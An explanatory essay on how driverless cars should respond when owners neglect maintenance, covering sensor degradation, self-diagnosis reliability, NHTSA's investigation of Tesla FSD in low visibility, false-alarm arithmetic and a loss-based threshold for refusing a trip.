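# When an autonomous system should refuse to operate because its owner neglected maintenance

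## What neglected maintenance does, and how a machine can respond

An autonomous system is a machine that does a job, such as driving a car or dosing a patient, without a person directing each step. It needs upkeep, including cleaning, calibration, new parts, inspections and software updates. Neglected maintenance is upkeep that the owner was instructed to do but didn't. In an ordinary car, the driver can make up for some of it by braking early when the brakes are soft or slowing down when the windscreen is smeared. A self-driving car has no such driver, so an engineer has to decide in advance how it will behave once its parts fall below the standard its designers assumed. Someone may die if the car keeps driving, but also if it refuses to move when a person urgently needs to travel.

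Suppose a privately owned driverless car has no steering wheel or pedals. Its lidar sensor, which measures distance by timing pulses of laser light, sits behind a clear cover that two winters of ice scraping have scratched. The owner has not replaced the cover, although the manual requires it. Camera calibration is four months overdue. The owner has also put off a software update for six weeks because there has never seemed to be a convenient time to take the car out of service for the hour it needs. One evening the owner has chest pains, gets in and tells the car to drive to a hospital 12 kilometres away, partly on a fast road.

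Tesla is offering selected private buyers the Cybercab, a two-seat driverless car, for $29,990 plus a mandatory $299 a month (Muller, *Tesla's Cybercab*, 2026). Deliveries are due to start in December 2026 (Potter, *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory*). The car has no controls that a person can use (TechSpot, *Tesla is selling the Cybercab to private buyers*, 2026), so nobody can drive it manually if it refuses to operate.

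### What the upkeep protects

A stopping-distance calculation shows most of the connection between maintenance and safety. A car moving at speed v, with a computer that takes t seconds to react and brakes that slow it at a rate a, needs a distance of vt + v²/2a to stop. If its sensors first detect a stationary obstacle at distance d, its highest safe speed is the one at which its stopping distance equals d. With a detection range of 120 metres, a one-second reaction and braking at 5 metres per second squared, that speed is 108 kilometres an hour. If a scratched sensor cover halves the range to 60 metres, the speed falls to 72, and if worn tyres also reduce the braking to 4, it falls to about 66. These inputs are only illustrative, but an owner's neglect can affect all three variables, since d depends on the sensors, t on the computer, and a on the actuators (the brakes, steering and motors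 that move the car, with the tyres they act through).

Sensors need clean, intact covers and regular calibration. A car stores each camera's position and direction, and vibration and heat slowly make those figures wrong. If the stored direction is off by one degree, the car misjudges the sideways position of a vehicle 100 metres ahead by about 1.75 metres, half the width of a typical lane. Radar is hardier, but dirt on its cover still weakens the signal. Computers need cooling and updates, some of which repair the software inside the sensors. Actuators need the same upkeep as in any car, including brake pads, fluid, tyres and steering joints, and it matters just as much.

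### Neglect, wear, failure and weather

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reviews camera, lidar and radar faults and sorts them by origin into hardware, environmental, calibration and software faults, with a fifth class for several causes acting together. Neglect is not one of the five classes and would be hard to add, because it can lead to faults in several of them. A scratched cover is a hardware fault, a missed service appointment may lead to a calibration fault, and a missing update may leave a software fault in place. Mud on a lidar window counts as environmental, in the same class as fog, although an owner can remove mud and can do nothing about fog. *Benchmarking LiDAR Sensors for Development and Evaluation of Automotive Perception* (2020) set aside dirt that builds up over a long time because simple maintenance controls it.

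Neglect differs from ordinary wear and sudden failure in that someone earlier failed to follow a maintenance instruction. A lidar loses range as its laser weakens with age, even if its owner is careful. This wear becomes neglect only when the owner skips a due inspection or replacement. Sudden failure may involve no lapse, as when vibration loosens a connector and cuts the lidar's power.

The car can't easily detect that fact. If its lidar stops returning points from beyond 60 metres, the cause could be an ageing laser, fog, mud or scratches. Self-diagnosis, meaning the machine's own checks of whether its sensors, computers and actuators work well enough, can detect the short range without identifying the cause. Combining data from several sensors helps the car drive but can make diagnosis harder. Possenti and colleagues point out that such fusion masks the degradation of one sensor without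 identifying which sensor is at fault or why.

This ignorance has only a limited effect on the decision about the trip. A scratched cover hides a pedestrian at 70 metres whether the owner scraped it for two winters or a lorry threw up gravel that morning. The owner's fault mainly affects who is liable if the car hits the pedestrian. The cause still matters somewhat for safety, because fog may lift within a kilometre, while a scratch will last the whole journey. A known lapse is also weak evidence of others that the car cannot measure, since an owner who let the calibration slide for four months may have neglected the brake fluid too. Both are equally good reasons to adjust a forecast whether or not the owner has an excuse.

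### When a part falls short

Every driving system has limits, even in perfect repair. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation, uses the term "operational design domain" for the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the makers designed a system to work. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) quotes the full definition, which includes restrictions of place and time of day. Potter reports that the Cybercab, for example, drives itself only within service areas in eight cities in Texas and Florida, and that Tesla can change those areas.

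A published operational design domain is based on a car in good condition. According to *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024), a vehicle's operation is limited mainly by sensor quality and actuator response, so as either declines, the range of conditions the car can handle shrinks, even though the map on the owner's phone stays the same.

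Engineers have names for what a system does at that point. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) found that these names were used loosely and sometimes in contradictory ways, and defined them more precisely in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*. For a given combination of faults f, they give a system an operability o(f) of 1 if it is safe and still does its job, 0 if it is safe but has stopped doing its job, and −1 otherwise. They then compare the system's remaining performance with its nominal performance, the level expected without faults.

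A fail-safe system has o(f) = 0. Electronic stability control, which brakes single wheels to stop a skid, is usually of this kind: after a fault it shuts down and turns on a warning light, and the driver continues without it. A fail-degraded system has o(f) = 1 but performs below nominal, like an engine in limp-home mode, which finishes the trip at reduced speed. A fail-operational system has o(f) = 1 and keeps all the performance its job requires. Stolte and colleagues illustrate the difference with electronic steering that has two motors. If one motor stops producing force, the steering is fail-operational when the other can supply all the steering force the car needs, and fail-degraded when it can supply only part of that force but enough to drive safely.

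Each of these labels applies to a system under a particular combination of faults. A label given to the whole system is invalid if the designers missed even one combination, and Stolte and colleagues note that the car industry regularly assumes a single fault at a time. That assumption is a poor fit for neglect, which can cause several faults at once. The car bound for the hospital has three lapses, and because all three come from the owner's habits, they will occur together more often than three unrelated breakdowns would. Neglect may impair both the lidar and the cameras that the designer counted on to compensate for it.

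### Five responses

*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) argues that a car with a fault shouldn't be treated as simply working or not working, because different faults leave different abilities intact. A poorly maintained machine can respond in five broad ways, which range roughly from least to most burdensome for the owner.

The car can continue as normal, perhaps storing a record for the workshop. This is right when the impairment is trivial or does not affect the current trip.

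The machine can warn its user. A warning light in an ordinary car works partly because the driver can respond by driving differently. A passenger in a driverless car can only decide whether to travel and whether to book a repair, and someone with chest pains will already have decided to travel. A warning that evening therefore adds almost no safety to the trip, though the same warning four months earlier might have prompted the owner to get the cameras calibrated.

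The machine can restrict itself, operating with less speed, range or power, or with fewer functions. Brettin and colleagues describe an earlier proposal by Colwell and others for a "Restricted Operational Domain", in which a sensor failure shortens the detection range and the car keeps driving, but in a smaller set of conditions than its makers designed it for. By the stopping-distance calculation above, a range of 60 metres is too short for a fast road at 100 kilometres an hour but more than enough for city streets at 50, so the car could take the streets and arrive some minutes later. The calculation covers only the lidar and the brakes, though. A camera that misplaces other vehicles is also a hazard at 50, and nobody can say how the missing update affects the risk without knowing what it fixes.

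The machine can refuse to start. It can also refuse to switch on its automated function when someone asks it to, which is much milder if the car has a steering wheel, since a neighbour could drive instead. In the case here, refusal leaves the car safely parked, but the owner has to find an ambulance.

The car can also stop during the trip. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) gives the general rule that when a failure means a vehicle no longer meets the requirements of its domain, it must either degrade its driving or move to a minimal risk condition, the stable and usually stopped state that an automated vehicle seeks when it cannot continue. If the car stops, the patient is left on a roadside between home and hospital, which is much worse than if the car had found the fault in the driveway.

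### Dates and measurements

A schedule trigger starts one of these responses when maintenance is overdue, whether or not anything has gone wrong. A condition trigger starts one when the machine measures an impairment in itself.

Schedule triggers are easy to build because they need little more than a calendar and a service record. Condition triggers must work out how the state of the parts affects what the machine can do. *A Prototypical Expert-Driven Approach Towards Capability-Based Monitoring of Automated Driving Systems* (Schubert, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a small system that does this for a research vehicle. The team first identified the abilities a manoeuvre requires. Holding a set speed, for instance, requires the car to accelerate, decelerate and estimate its own motion. They then linked each ability to the components it depends on, such as the wheel motors, the two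 hydraulic brake units and the positioning sensors. A Bayesian network uses conditional probabilities to compute from component measurements whether each ability is still good enough, and the software that chooses manoeuvres receives the result. The strengths of the links came from expert judgement, and Schubert and colleagues warn that releasing a safety-critical monitor on that basis would be risky. The design still shows that a condition trigger must translate a component fault, such as a weak brake unit, into its effect on the car, such as no longer being able to stop hard enough for the road.

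The two kinds of trigger can contradict each other. A car that has spent four months in a garage may be overdue for calibration even though its cameras are still correctly aligned. Refusing the hospital trip because of the date alone would then be a false refusal, since the car was fit for the task. Conversely, a car may leave the workshop with all its maintenance done, then hit a kerb on the way home and knock a camera out of alignment. A schedule trigger would still allow any trip because the maintenance record is up to date.

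The hospital car can measure its lidar range, so a condition trigger can act on the scratches. Its camera calibration is overdue, and the car could check the cameras' aim by comparing their view with the lidar's, although the scratches make that comparison less reliable. For the software update, the car has only the schedule to go on, because no sensor detects a missing patch and the defect it repairs may produce no symptom until it causes a failure. A missed date is therefore a good reason to warn and to check further. It is a weak reason to refuse when the car can measure the possible fault, and a stronger one when it can't.

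### A private owner and a fleet

Most driverless cars so far have belonged to fleets, which have depots with mechanics. If a robotaxi fails its morning check, the operator sends another car, and the passenger may never know. The operator can be strict because a false refusal takes only one vehicle out of service for a few hours. A private owner usually has no second driverless car, and months can pass without a trained person inspecting the one they have. A private car therefore depends more on self-diagnosis, and its refusals do more harm.

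Tensor, which plans to sell a driverless car for personal use, has built into the car some of the maintenance a depot would do. Tomorrow's World Today reports that the car is meant to run without daily supervision from a technician. Automotive Dive lists covers that shield the sensors from dust and pollen when the car is idle, and wipers and nozzles that clean them. Autonomous Vehicle International adds start-up checks and automatic management of maintenance and updates. These features would deal with mud and probably with forgotten updates, but cleaning a scratched sensor would not repair it. The car also has a folding steering wheel, so its owner could still drive if the automated function refused to switch on.

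Tesla has tried to remove one of the owner's reasons for neglecting maintenance, which is expense. Muller reports that the Cybercab subscription includes routine maintenance, even tyres and windscreen replacements. Owners may still skip it because it is inconvenient or because they forget, and nobody, including Tesla, knows how well the approach works. Potter, in *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026*, writes that the company regards the first private deliveries as a small pilot to study what happens once the cars leave its direct control. Tesla still keeps a good deal of control, since the sales contract lets it disable a car remotely if the owner resells it without permission.

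## How reliably a machine can detect its own impairment

A condition trigger can act only on what self-diagnosis reports. If the hospital car's lidar has lost half its range and the checks miss it, the car will take the fast road at full speed, even if the rule for slowing it down is well written. If the checks report a loss that isn't there, the owner may be stuck in the driveway with chest pains. Carmakers rarely publish how often either error happens, so the best public evidence comes from one university test programme and one regulator's investigation.

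### The checks, from start-up to the road

The first checks run when someone switches the car on. Each sensor and control unit confirms that it has power, that its memory reads back correctly and that it can exchange messages with the others. A brake controller may also run its pump and valves briefly and measure the pressure. These tests are good at finding dead parts but poor at finding a sensor that works electrically but measures poorly. For example, a lidar whose range has dropped from 120 metres to 60 can still measure the distance to a garage wall a few metres away just as well.

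Software that detects a blocked camera searches for patches that stay still or blurred while the rest of the picture moves, because mud on the lens moves with the car. For *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, a Virginia Tech study for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues (2025) asked four carmakers, four suppliers and a service association how production cars do this. Some cars compare the picture with readings from motion sensors. If the car turns and part of the image doesn't shift, something is probably covering the lens. Radars have no picture to inspect, so they estimate the distance at which they typically detect objects and treat a fall in that distance as a blockage. One engineer mentioned that a sensor with 75 percent of its view blocked can in some cases keep half its range,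 so the amount of dirt is at best a rough guide to the range that remains.

Signal statistics can pick up slower changes. A lidar can compare the number, strength and maximum range of its returning pulses with its records from when it was new. A cover that gets more scratched each winter should show up as a gradual decline. To judge the measurements, the system can use a physical model that predicts each one and treat any large gap as a fault, or it can use software trained on records of healthy and faulty operation. That training requires examples of the faults, and examples of faults caused by neglect are scarce. When the Virginia Tech team searched repair shops and junkyards for naturally worn parts, it found too little variety and had to make its own worn parts.

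A car with several kinds of sensor can also check them against each other. If the radar places a lorry 50 metres ahead and the camera places it at 42, at least one is wrong, but the two readings alone don't show which. With a third sensor, the car can reject the reading that disagrees with the other two, provided those two sensors are sound.

Calibration checks look for a sensor that works but points the wrong way. On a straight road, the lane lines should appear to meet at a particular spot in the picture. If they consistently meet somewhere else, the camera has probably moved. One engineer told Stowe and colleagues that this self-alignment runs all the time and compensates for small shifts as the car ages. Beyond a certain angle, the software can no longer correct the error and the car needs a workshop. Yet the motoring association AAA, whose guidance the study cites, warns that miscalibration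 is a fault that cars tend not to report. To measure the effect of miscalibration, the Virginia Tech team moved a camera from one saloon to another of similar size, which changed its tilt by a few degrees and its height by a few centimetres. The camera then misplaced a parked car by several metres, with the largest error when the parked car was far away. A start-up test would have passed the camera because nothing in it was broken.

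The last step is to work out from all this what the vehicle can still do. The Bayesian network that Schubert and colleagues built for a research vehicle did this for accelerating and braking. The calculation is simpler for the lidar, but the monitor has to allow for its own error. Suppose it estimates the scratched lidar's range at 60 metres, give or take 10. On good tyres, planning for 50 metres instead of 60 cuts the highest safe speed from 72 kilometres an hour to about 64. The vaguer the estimate, the slower the vehicle must go, even if the lidar is no worse. Some sensors on sale give such a monitor what it needs by attaching a confidence value to a weakened measurement. Others, according to the engineers in the Virginia Tech interviews, report no problem until they fail completely.

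### Faults in the computer

The computer that runs these checks can fail too. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each block of data, commonly 8 for every 64, so that the hardware can identify a single flipped bit. The hardware then flips the bit back and adds one to a counter. It can detect two flipped bits but not repair them, and three or more may go unnoticed or cause it to "correct" the wrong bit. A chip whose corrections climb from month to month probably needs replacing.

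A watchdog timer is a small separate clock that the main program must reset at fixed intervals, say every tenth of a second. If the program hangs, the clock runs out and restarts the computer or switches to a backup. But a program can still reset its watchdog on time while computing the wrong steering angle. Running the same instructions on two processor cores catches some of these errors, because a comparator stops the system if their answers differ. With three cores, the system can discard the answer that differs from the other two and keep running. The extra cores use chip area and power, and the large processors that interpret camera and lidar data are often too expensive to duplicate in full.

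Overheating is easier to catch because processors measure their own temperature. A dusty fan filter or low coolant makes a processor run hot, and the processor slows down to prevent damage, so the car reacts later. If the reaction time rises from 1 second to 1.5, the highest safe speed for a clean lidar with 120 metres of range drops from 108 kilometres an hour to about 101. Time stamps on each processed frame show the delay, so a monitor should detect it reliably.

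Silent data corruption is much harder to detect. A processor returns a wrong result with no error signal, perhaps only on one core and only for certain numbers, and every later calculation treats the result as correct. Most of what engineers know about it comes from data centres. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild et al., 2021) reported a few such cores per several thousand machines at Google. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang et al., 2023) studied more than a million processors at Alibaba and found the fault in 3.61 of every 10,000. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 cars with one processor each would include about 36 cars with faulty processors.

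The chips that train AI models are closer to those in a driverless car. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 processors, and attributed six of them to silent data corruption. That is about one case per 400 processor-years, counting only cases that someone noticed and traced. The rate in cars could be higher, because their processors endure more heat and vibration than a server's, or lower, because they may be tested more strictly. Wang and colleagues found that heat triggered some of the faults, so a neglected cooling system could also cause harm by triggering them.

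### Why faults slip through

Comparing components reveals a fault only if they fail separately, and neglect tends to impair several at once. Left and right sensors on the same car age together, so a check for differences between them may find none. If the car realigns its cameras using a lidar whose bracket has bent, the two will agree but both will be wrong. The hospital car is also six weeks behind on its software update, and identical processor cores running the same unpatched software will give the same wrong answer.

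Other faults go undetected because the bad data looks normal. A covered radar that receives no echoes produces much the same output as a working radar on an empty road, and a tilted camera still produces a sharp picture. Stowe and colleagues found that some coverings even reduced the uncertainty in a sensor's readings, probably because they filtered out weak reflections, leaving only the strong ones from the target car. One short-range radar reported the target more often behind the heaviest layer of body filler and metal mesh than behind the lighter layers. A monitor that checks only for noisy signals would have rated that radar as healthy.

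Monitors that learn what is normal can miss slow wear. If the software updates its baseline for lidar returns every month, the baseline declines with the sensor, and no single month looks bad. Using the factory values as a fixed reference avoids this but produces more false alarms as harmless ageing accumulates. The monitoring hardware can also fail, as diesel exhaust sensors have in some trucks.

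### Sandblasted covers and three production cars

In the Virginia Tech study, Stowe and colleagues wanted to know how long-term wear affects cameras, radars and lidars, and in turn the driver-assistance functions that rely on them. They started from the fact that the average car or light truck on US roads was 12.1 years old in 2021, while one large supplier gave some of its long-range radars an expected life of 10 years or 10,000 hours.

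They simulated wear with removable panels that could slide in front of any sensor. For cameras and lidars, they sandblasted thin acrylic sheets with 1, 5 or 10 passes to imitate pitting and scratching, and coated others with silicone sealant to imitate tree sap. Other sheets had 3, 6 or 12 coats of shellac, a film of vapour from heated plastic, or a tint. For radars, they covered plastic panels with blacktop sealant, epoxy, steel-reinforced epoxy, spruce needles, or body filler over metal mesh, which imitated a bad bumper repair. Every type had low, medium and high versions. They then mounted the sensors on the roof of a 2010 Chevrolet Impala and drove it towards an identical Impala, using precise satellite positioning to measure the target's true position.

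The heaviest sandblasting reduced the number of points the most expensive lidar received from the other car, about 13 metres away, from 2,050 to 62, and their average intensity from 24.1 to 4.9. Sixty-two points may still be enough to notice a car at that distance, but longer distances are a bigger worry. If the number of points falls with the square of the distance, as simple geometry suggests, the clean lidar would receive about 128 points from a car 52 metres away and the sandblasted one about four. The true figure could be lower, because weak echoes can disappear into noise.

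Other coverings had less effect, and a thicker layer was not always worse. At the same distance, a cheaper solid-state lidar received 495 points through clear air, 428 through a thin layer of sealant, 454 through a medium layer and 303 through a thick one. The team's method also made the sensors look somewhat better than they would in traffic, because it used the target's known position to pick out its points, whereas a car has to find the target first.

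The last stage used three unnamed production cars, each with a radar and a camera. The team covered the radar, left the camera clear and drove each car at 40 kilometres an hour towards a stationary dummy car. They recorded whether the collision warning sounded and whether the automatic emergency brakes came on.

| Car | Degraded radar conditions run | Conditions in which warning and braking failed | Fault message |
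|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 | 14 | 6 | After about 15 minutes, in a separate re-run |
| Vehicle 2 | 15 | 0 | None |
| Vehicle 3 | 15 | 0 | Yes, during the tests |

Vehicle 1 is the worrying case because the two functions always worked or failed together, so a driver would not have noticed the braking gradually weaken. Adaptive cruise control, which also uses the radar, engaged in every test, so a driver could easily have assumed the radar was fine. To find out whether the car could diagnose itself, the team covered a radar with the thickest steel-reinforced epoxy and repeated the braking test. After about three runs over about 15 minutes, the dashboard showed a message that the radar functions were unavailable and a symbol indicating that the car needed service.

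The message may have been delayed because a radar on a nearly empty test track has few objects to miss, in which case a busy road would expose the fault sooner. The message went away after the team removed the panel and restarted the car, but nobody tested whether a restart alone would clear it. If it would, an owner who makes only short trips might never see the message. A 12-kilometre trip to hospital, for example, might be over in 15 minutes.

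Vehicle 3 is harder to classify because it warned although both functions still worked. To a driver this looks like a false alarm, but the radar was covered and the camera was probably compensating. A warning that the car has lost its backup is correct and useful, though it is weak grounds for refusing to move. Vehicle 2 neither failed nor warned. Its radar may have worked through every panel, or its camera may have compensated for a blocked radar without the car telling the driver. The tests can't show which explanation is right, because the team never covered both sensors at once.

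In camera tests on two of the cars, Vehicle 1 failed to detect the dashed yellow line on its left about 60 percent of the time even with a clean camera, though it did much better with the solid white line on its right. A monitor that treated every missed line as a camera fault would raise constant false alarms on that road, and one tolerant enough to avoid them might miss a real fault.

These results show what can happen but are a poor basis for estimating how often. The team ran each condition only once on each car. A car that failed three times in ten would still pass a single run 70 percent of the time, so reliable rates need far larger samples. The tests also used only three cars and a stationary dummy on a straight track, which can't represent the wider market or real traffic. The team deliberately made some of the damage worse than anything it had collected from real vehicles. The damage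 also appeared all at once when the panels were fitted, whereas a neglected cover deteriorates over years, which may make the damage easier or harder to detect depending on how the monitor works. All three cars had drivers, too. Several manufacturers told Stowe and colleagues that they would disable an assistance function with a degraded sensor because the driver is responsible for driving safely, but a driverless car has no driver to rely on.

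### Late warnings in Teslas

NHTSA has been examining the same ability in cars on public roads. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system steers, brakes and accelerates under a driver's supervision and relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view was no longer good enough and warn the driver. In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD, PE24031, after four crashes in poor visibility.

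The agency had counted nine incidents, including one death and one injury, when it closed that evaluation on 18 March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records contained more crashes of the same kind, and in each one FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

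The investigation concerns glare and airborne obscurants such as dust and fog, not neglected maintenance. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle cannot clear, and contrasts them with rain, which wipers can handle. The case still matters for neglected cars because their software must also recognise when a picture contains too little information to drive by. Any developer would think to test fog and glare, but a windscreen hazed by years of grit, which makes glare worse, is a less obvious test case.

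Tesla started work on an update to improve the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. The company estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. Even if it had prevented all three, which Tesla did not claim, the other six would still have happened.

NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on the day it closed the evaluation. The new case covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA is now concerned about the updated software as well as the original. It is also reviewing six more recent incidents that may be related. TTNews reported that the upgrade could provide the basis for a recall.

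In July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 detailed requests. In one, it asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A correct detection is of little use if the driver doesn't notice the message. In others, it asked how much time passes between an obstruction coming into view, the software recognising it and the driver receiving an alert. A driverless car keeps moving during that interval, which leaves it less distance to stop. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car braking at 5 metres per second squared needs six seconds to stop, so an alarm one second before impact can do little more than make the crash less severe.

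Tesla asked for more time, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of the 24 answers to 23 September 2026. The analysis still appears to be open as of early December, with no recall reported.

### What an alarm is worth

NHTSA also asked Tesla for the four counts needed to judge a detector: correct alarms, false alarms, missed faults and cases where it correctly raised no alarm. Two rates summarise these counts. The detection rate is the share of impaired starts at which self-diagnosis reports an impairment, and the rest are missed faults. The false-alarm rate is the share of unimpaired starts at which it reports one.

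The chance that an alarm is real depends on how common impairment is, as well as on the detection and false-alarm rates. Suppose a hypothetical car is impaired at 1 percent of starts, and its checks detect 90 percent of impairments and raise a false alarm at 2 percent of sound starts. In 10,000 starts, the car is impaired at 100, and the checks catch 90 of them. The other 9,900 starts are sound, but the checks raise false alarms at 198 of them. Only 90 of the 288 alarms, about 31 percent, are real, so if the car refused to start at every alarm, more than two-thirds of its refusals would be false.

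In general, if p is the share of starts that are impaired, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

When impairment is rare, the share of alarms that are real depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. Raising the detection rate from 90 to 100 percent increases that share only from 31 to 34 percent, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 2 to 0.2 percent increases it from 31 to 82 percent. For an owner who starts the car four times a day, a 2 percent rate means about 29 false alarms a year. Reducing that to one a year would require a rate of about 0.07 percent.

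The absence of an alarm is more informative. The car starts without an alarm 9,712 times, and only 10 of those starts are impaired, so the risk of impairment is about 0.1 percent, a tenth of the original figure. This assumes that the 90 percent detection rate applies to the fault in question. If the fault is a missing software patch that no sensor can detect, the detection rate is zero, and the absence of an alarm is no evidence that the patch is installed.

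An engineer can usually trade missed faults for false alarms, or the reverse, by moving the alarm threshold. A lidar monitor that reports a fault when returns fall 20 percent below normal will catch more scratched covers than one set at 50 percent, but it will also raise more false alarms on wet mornings. NHTSA has asked Tesla what it changed to reduce false detections and whether those changes also reduced true ones. Where to set the threshold for a refusal depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

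A second check can make an alarm more likely to be real without changing the threshold. Suppose it has the same two rates as the first check and its errors are independent of the first check's. If the car acts only when both checks raise the alarm, it acts on 81 of the 90 real alarms but only about 4 of the 198 false ones, so 95 percent of the alarms it acts on are real. But missed faults rise from 10 to 19. If the car instead acts when either check raises the alarm, it misses only one impaired start but has 392 false alarms.

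| Rule, per 10,000 starts | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Missed faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 90 | 198 | 31% | 10 |
| Two independent checks, both must agree | 81 | 4 | 95% | 19 |
| Two independent checks, either is enough | 99 | 392 | 20% | 1 |
| Both must agree, but the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 81 | 99 | 45% | 19 |

The last row probably describes most cars better. If low sun causes an error in the first camera check, it may well cause the same error in the second, so repeating the test in the same driveway adds very little. A useful second check relies on different physics or different circumstances. The hospital car could measure its lidar range against a building at a mapped distance, then compare the lidar with the radar once it is moving slowly down the street. Asking the owner to wipe the cover before another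 test would also help, since an alarm that then disappears was probably caused by dirt, but someone with chest pains may not be able to do it.

The maintenance record can also serve as evidence, because an overdue date can change how likely an impairment was before the check ran. If cars with a long-overdue service were impaired at 10 percent of starts instead of 1 percent, the same single check with the same error rates would be right in 83 percent of its alarms. A schedule trigger that is too weak to justify a refusal on its own could therefore make a condition trigger much more believable. The size of this effect depends on how strongly missed maintenance predicts impairment, and nobody yet has the data to measure that for privately owned driverless cars.

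## Weighing the risk of operating against the risk of refusing

The right response to an alarm, even a trustworthy one, depends on what the machine is needed for. Suppose the hospital car raises an alarm that has a 31 percent chance of being real, as in the single-check example above. Refusing to drive may be right on an ordinary evening but wrong when the owner has chest pains. To decide, an engineer needs to know how likely the car is to be impaired, how much harm an impaired car would do on this trip and how much harm a refusal would do. Some neglected parts never raise an alarm, so the engineer has to use the neglect itself to estimate how likely the car is to be impaired.

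### What a skipped test adds

Some safety functions do nothing until an emergency. A driverless car may carry a second brake controller that acts only if the main one fails. If the second controller breaks, the car drives as before, and nobody finds out until a mechanic tests it or the main controller fails. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides on reliability engineering by Lundteigen and Rausand, derives the probability that such a function will be out of action when an emergency comes.

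Let λ be the rate at which hidden faults arise, per hour, and suppose a test at time 0 showed that the controller was sound. The chance that it has failed by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt while that product is small. An emergency can come at any moment before the next test, at time τ, so the useful figure is the average of λt over the whole interval. Since λt climbs in a straight line from 0 to λτ, its average is half the final value:

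average probability of failure on demand ≈ λτ/2.

If the controller develops an average of one hidden fault per million hours and is tested every year, or 8,760 hours, the average probability that it is out of action is 0.0044, so it would fail in about one emergency in 230. If the owner has it tested only every three years, the probability is 0.013, or about one emergency in 76. Averaged over many cars, the controller is out of action for 38 hours a year with annual tests and 115 hours a year with tests every three years.

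An owner who skips these tests will nearly always seem to have been right. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a component with twice this fault rate would pass about 56 yearly tests before it failed one. At a site with 25 such components, though, testing would find a failure about every two years. A private owner may therefore never see the evidence a fleet operator gets that the tests are worth doing.

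The formula assumes a constant fault rate, tests that leave the part as good as new, quick repairs and rare emergencies. The fault rate of a part that wears out is not constant, so a long delay is worse for that part than the formula suggests. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, guidance from the UK's Health and Safety Executive, limits the formula to functions that face at most one demand a year and at most two demands per test interval. The car uses its lidar every second, so the formula does not apply to the scratched cover. The engineer must also count only the hours during which the part ages. If the controller ages only while the car is running, and the car runs for 400 hours a year, the yearly figure drops from 0.0044 to 0.0002.

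Self-diagnosis makes the system less dependent on workshop tests. If a daily self-check finds 90 percent of faults, the average probability of failure on demand falls to about 0.00045 with yearly workshop tests. It still rises to 0.0013 if the owner has the system tested only every three years, because the daily check never finds the other 10 percent.

Duplicating the function helps much more, at least in theory. For two identical channels, either of which is enough, Lundteigen and Rausand give an average of (λτ)²/3. That is 0.000026 with yearly tests and 0.00023 with a test every three years, so tripling the interval raises the average ninefold, though it remains far lower than with a single channel. But if a tenth of the faults disable both channels at once, their method gives 0.00046 and 0.0015, nearly all of it from these shared faults, which neglect makes more likely.

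A fault that has been found is still a risk if the machine keeps working while it waits for repair. In the same two-channel example, a month of operation with both channels disconnected adds 0.0015 to the average, nearly 60 times the contribution from hidden faults. Someone who keeps driving for a month after learning of the fault may run more risk than someone who was slightly late with the test.

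The relevant figure for a decision about one trip is λt, the chance that a fault has appeared since the last test. Three years after the test it is 0.026, twice the average. This rising chance is the best justification for a schedule trigger. The machine can act without a measured impairment if nothing on board can detect the fault, if someone knows roughly how fast such faults arise, and if the chance has grown too large for the trip. The acceptable chance depends on the harm that operating could cause and the harm that refusing could cause.

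### The refusal threshold

Let p be the probability that the machine is impaired for the task. Let L0 be the expected loss from operating when it is healthy, L1 the expected loss from operating when it is impaired, and R the expected loss from refusing. All three losses must be in the same units and cover everyone affected, including people outside the car. L0 is above zero because healthy cars crash too. R includes the danger of whatever the person does instead.

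The expected loss from operating is pL1 + (1 − p)L0, so refusing is better when this exceeds R. If L1 is greater than L0, that happens when

p > (R − L0)/(L1 − L0).

The numerator is the extra loss from a false refusal, and the denominator is the extra harm the impairment causes. Adding the same amount to all three losses doesn't change the threshold. The machine should always refuse if R is below L0, because the threshold is then negative, and never refuse if R is above L1, because the threshold then exceeds 100 percent.

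| Illustrative case | L0 | L1 | R | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, taxi available | 1 | 101 | 11 | 10% |
| Defibrillator, no substitute | 20 | 80 | 95 | 125%, so never refuse |

These numbers are invented, and only their proportions matter. If the car refuses to drive, its owner takes a taxi, which means a fare, a short delay and a small risk of a crash in the taxi. The threshold for refusing is (11 − 1)/(101 − 1), or 10 percent, and an alarm with a 31 percent chance of being real is well above it. Driving would carry an expected loss of 32, against 11 for refusing. The car should therefore refuse, even though most such refusals would be false, because each false refusal does little harm.

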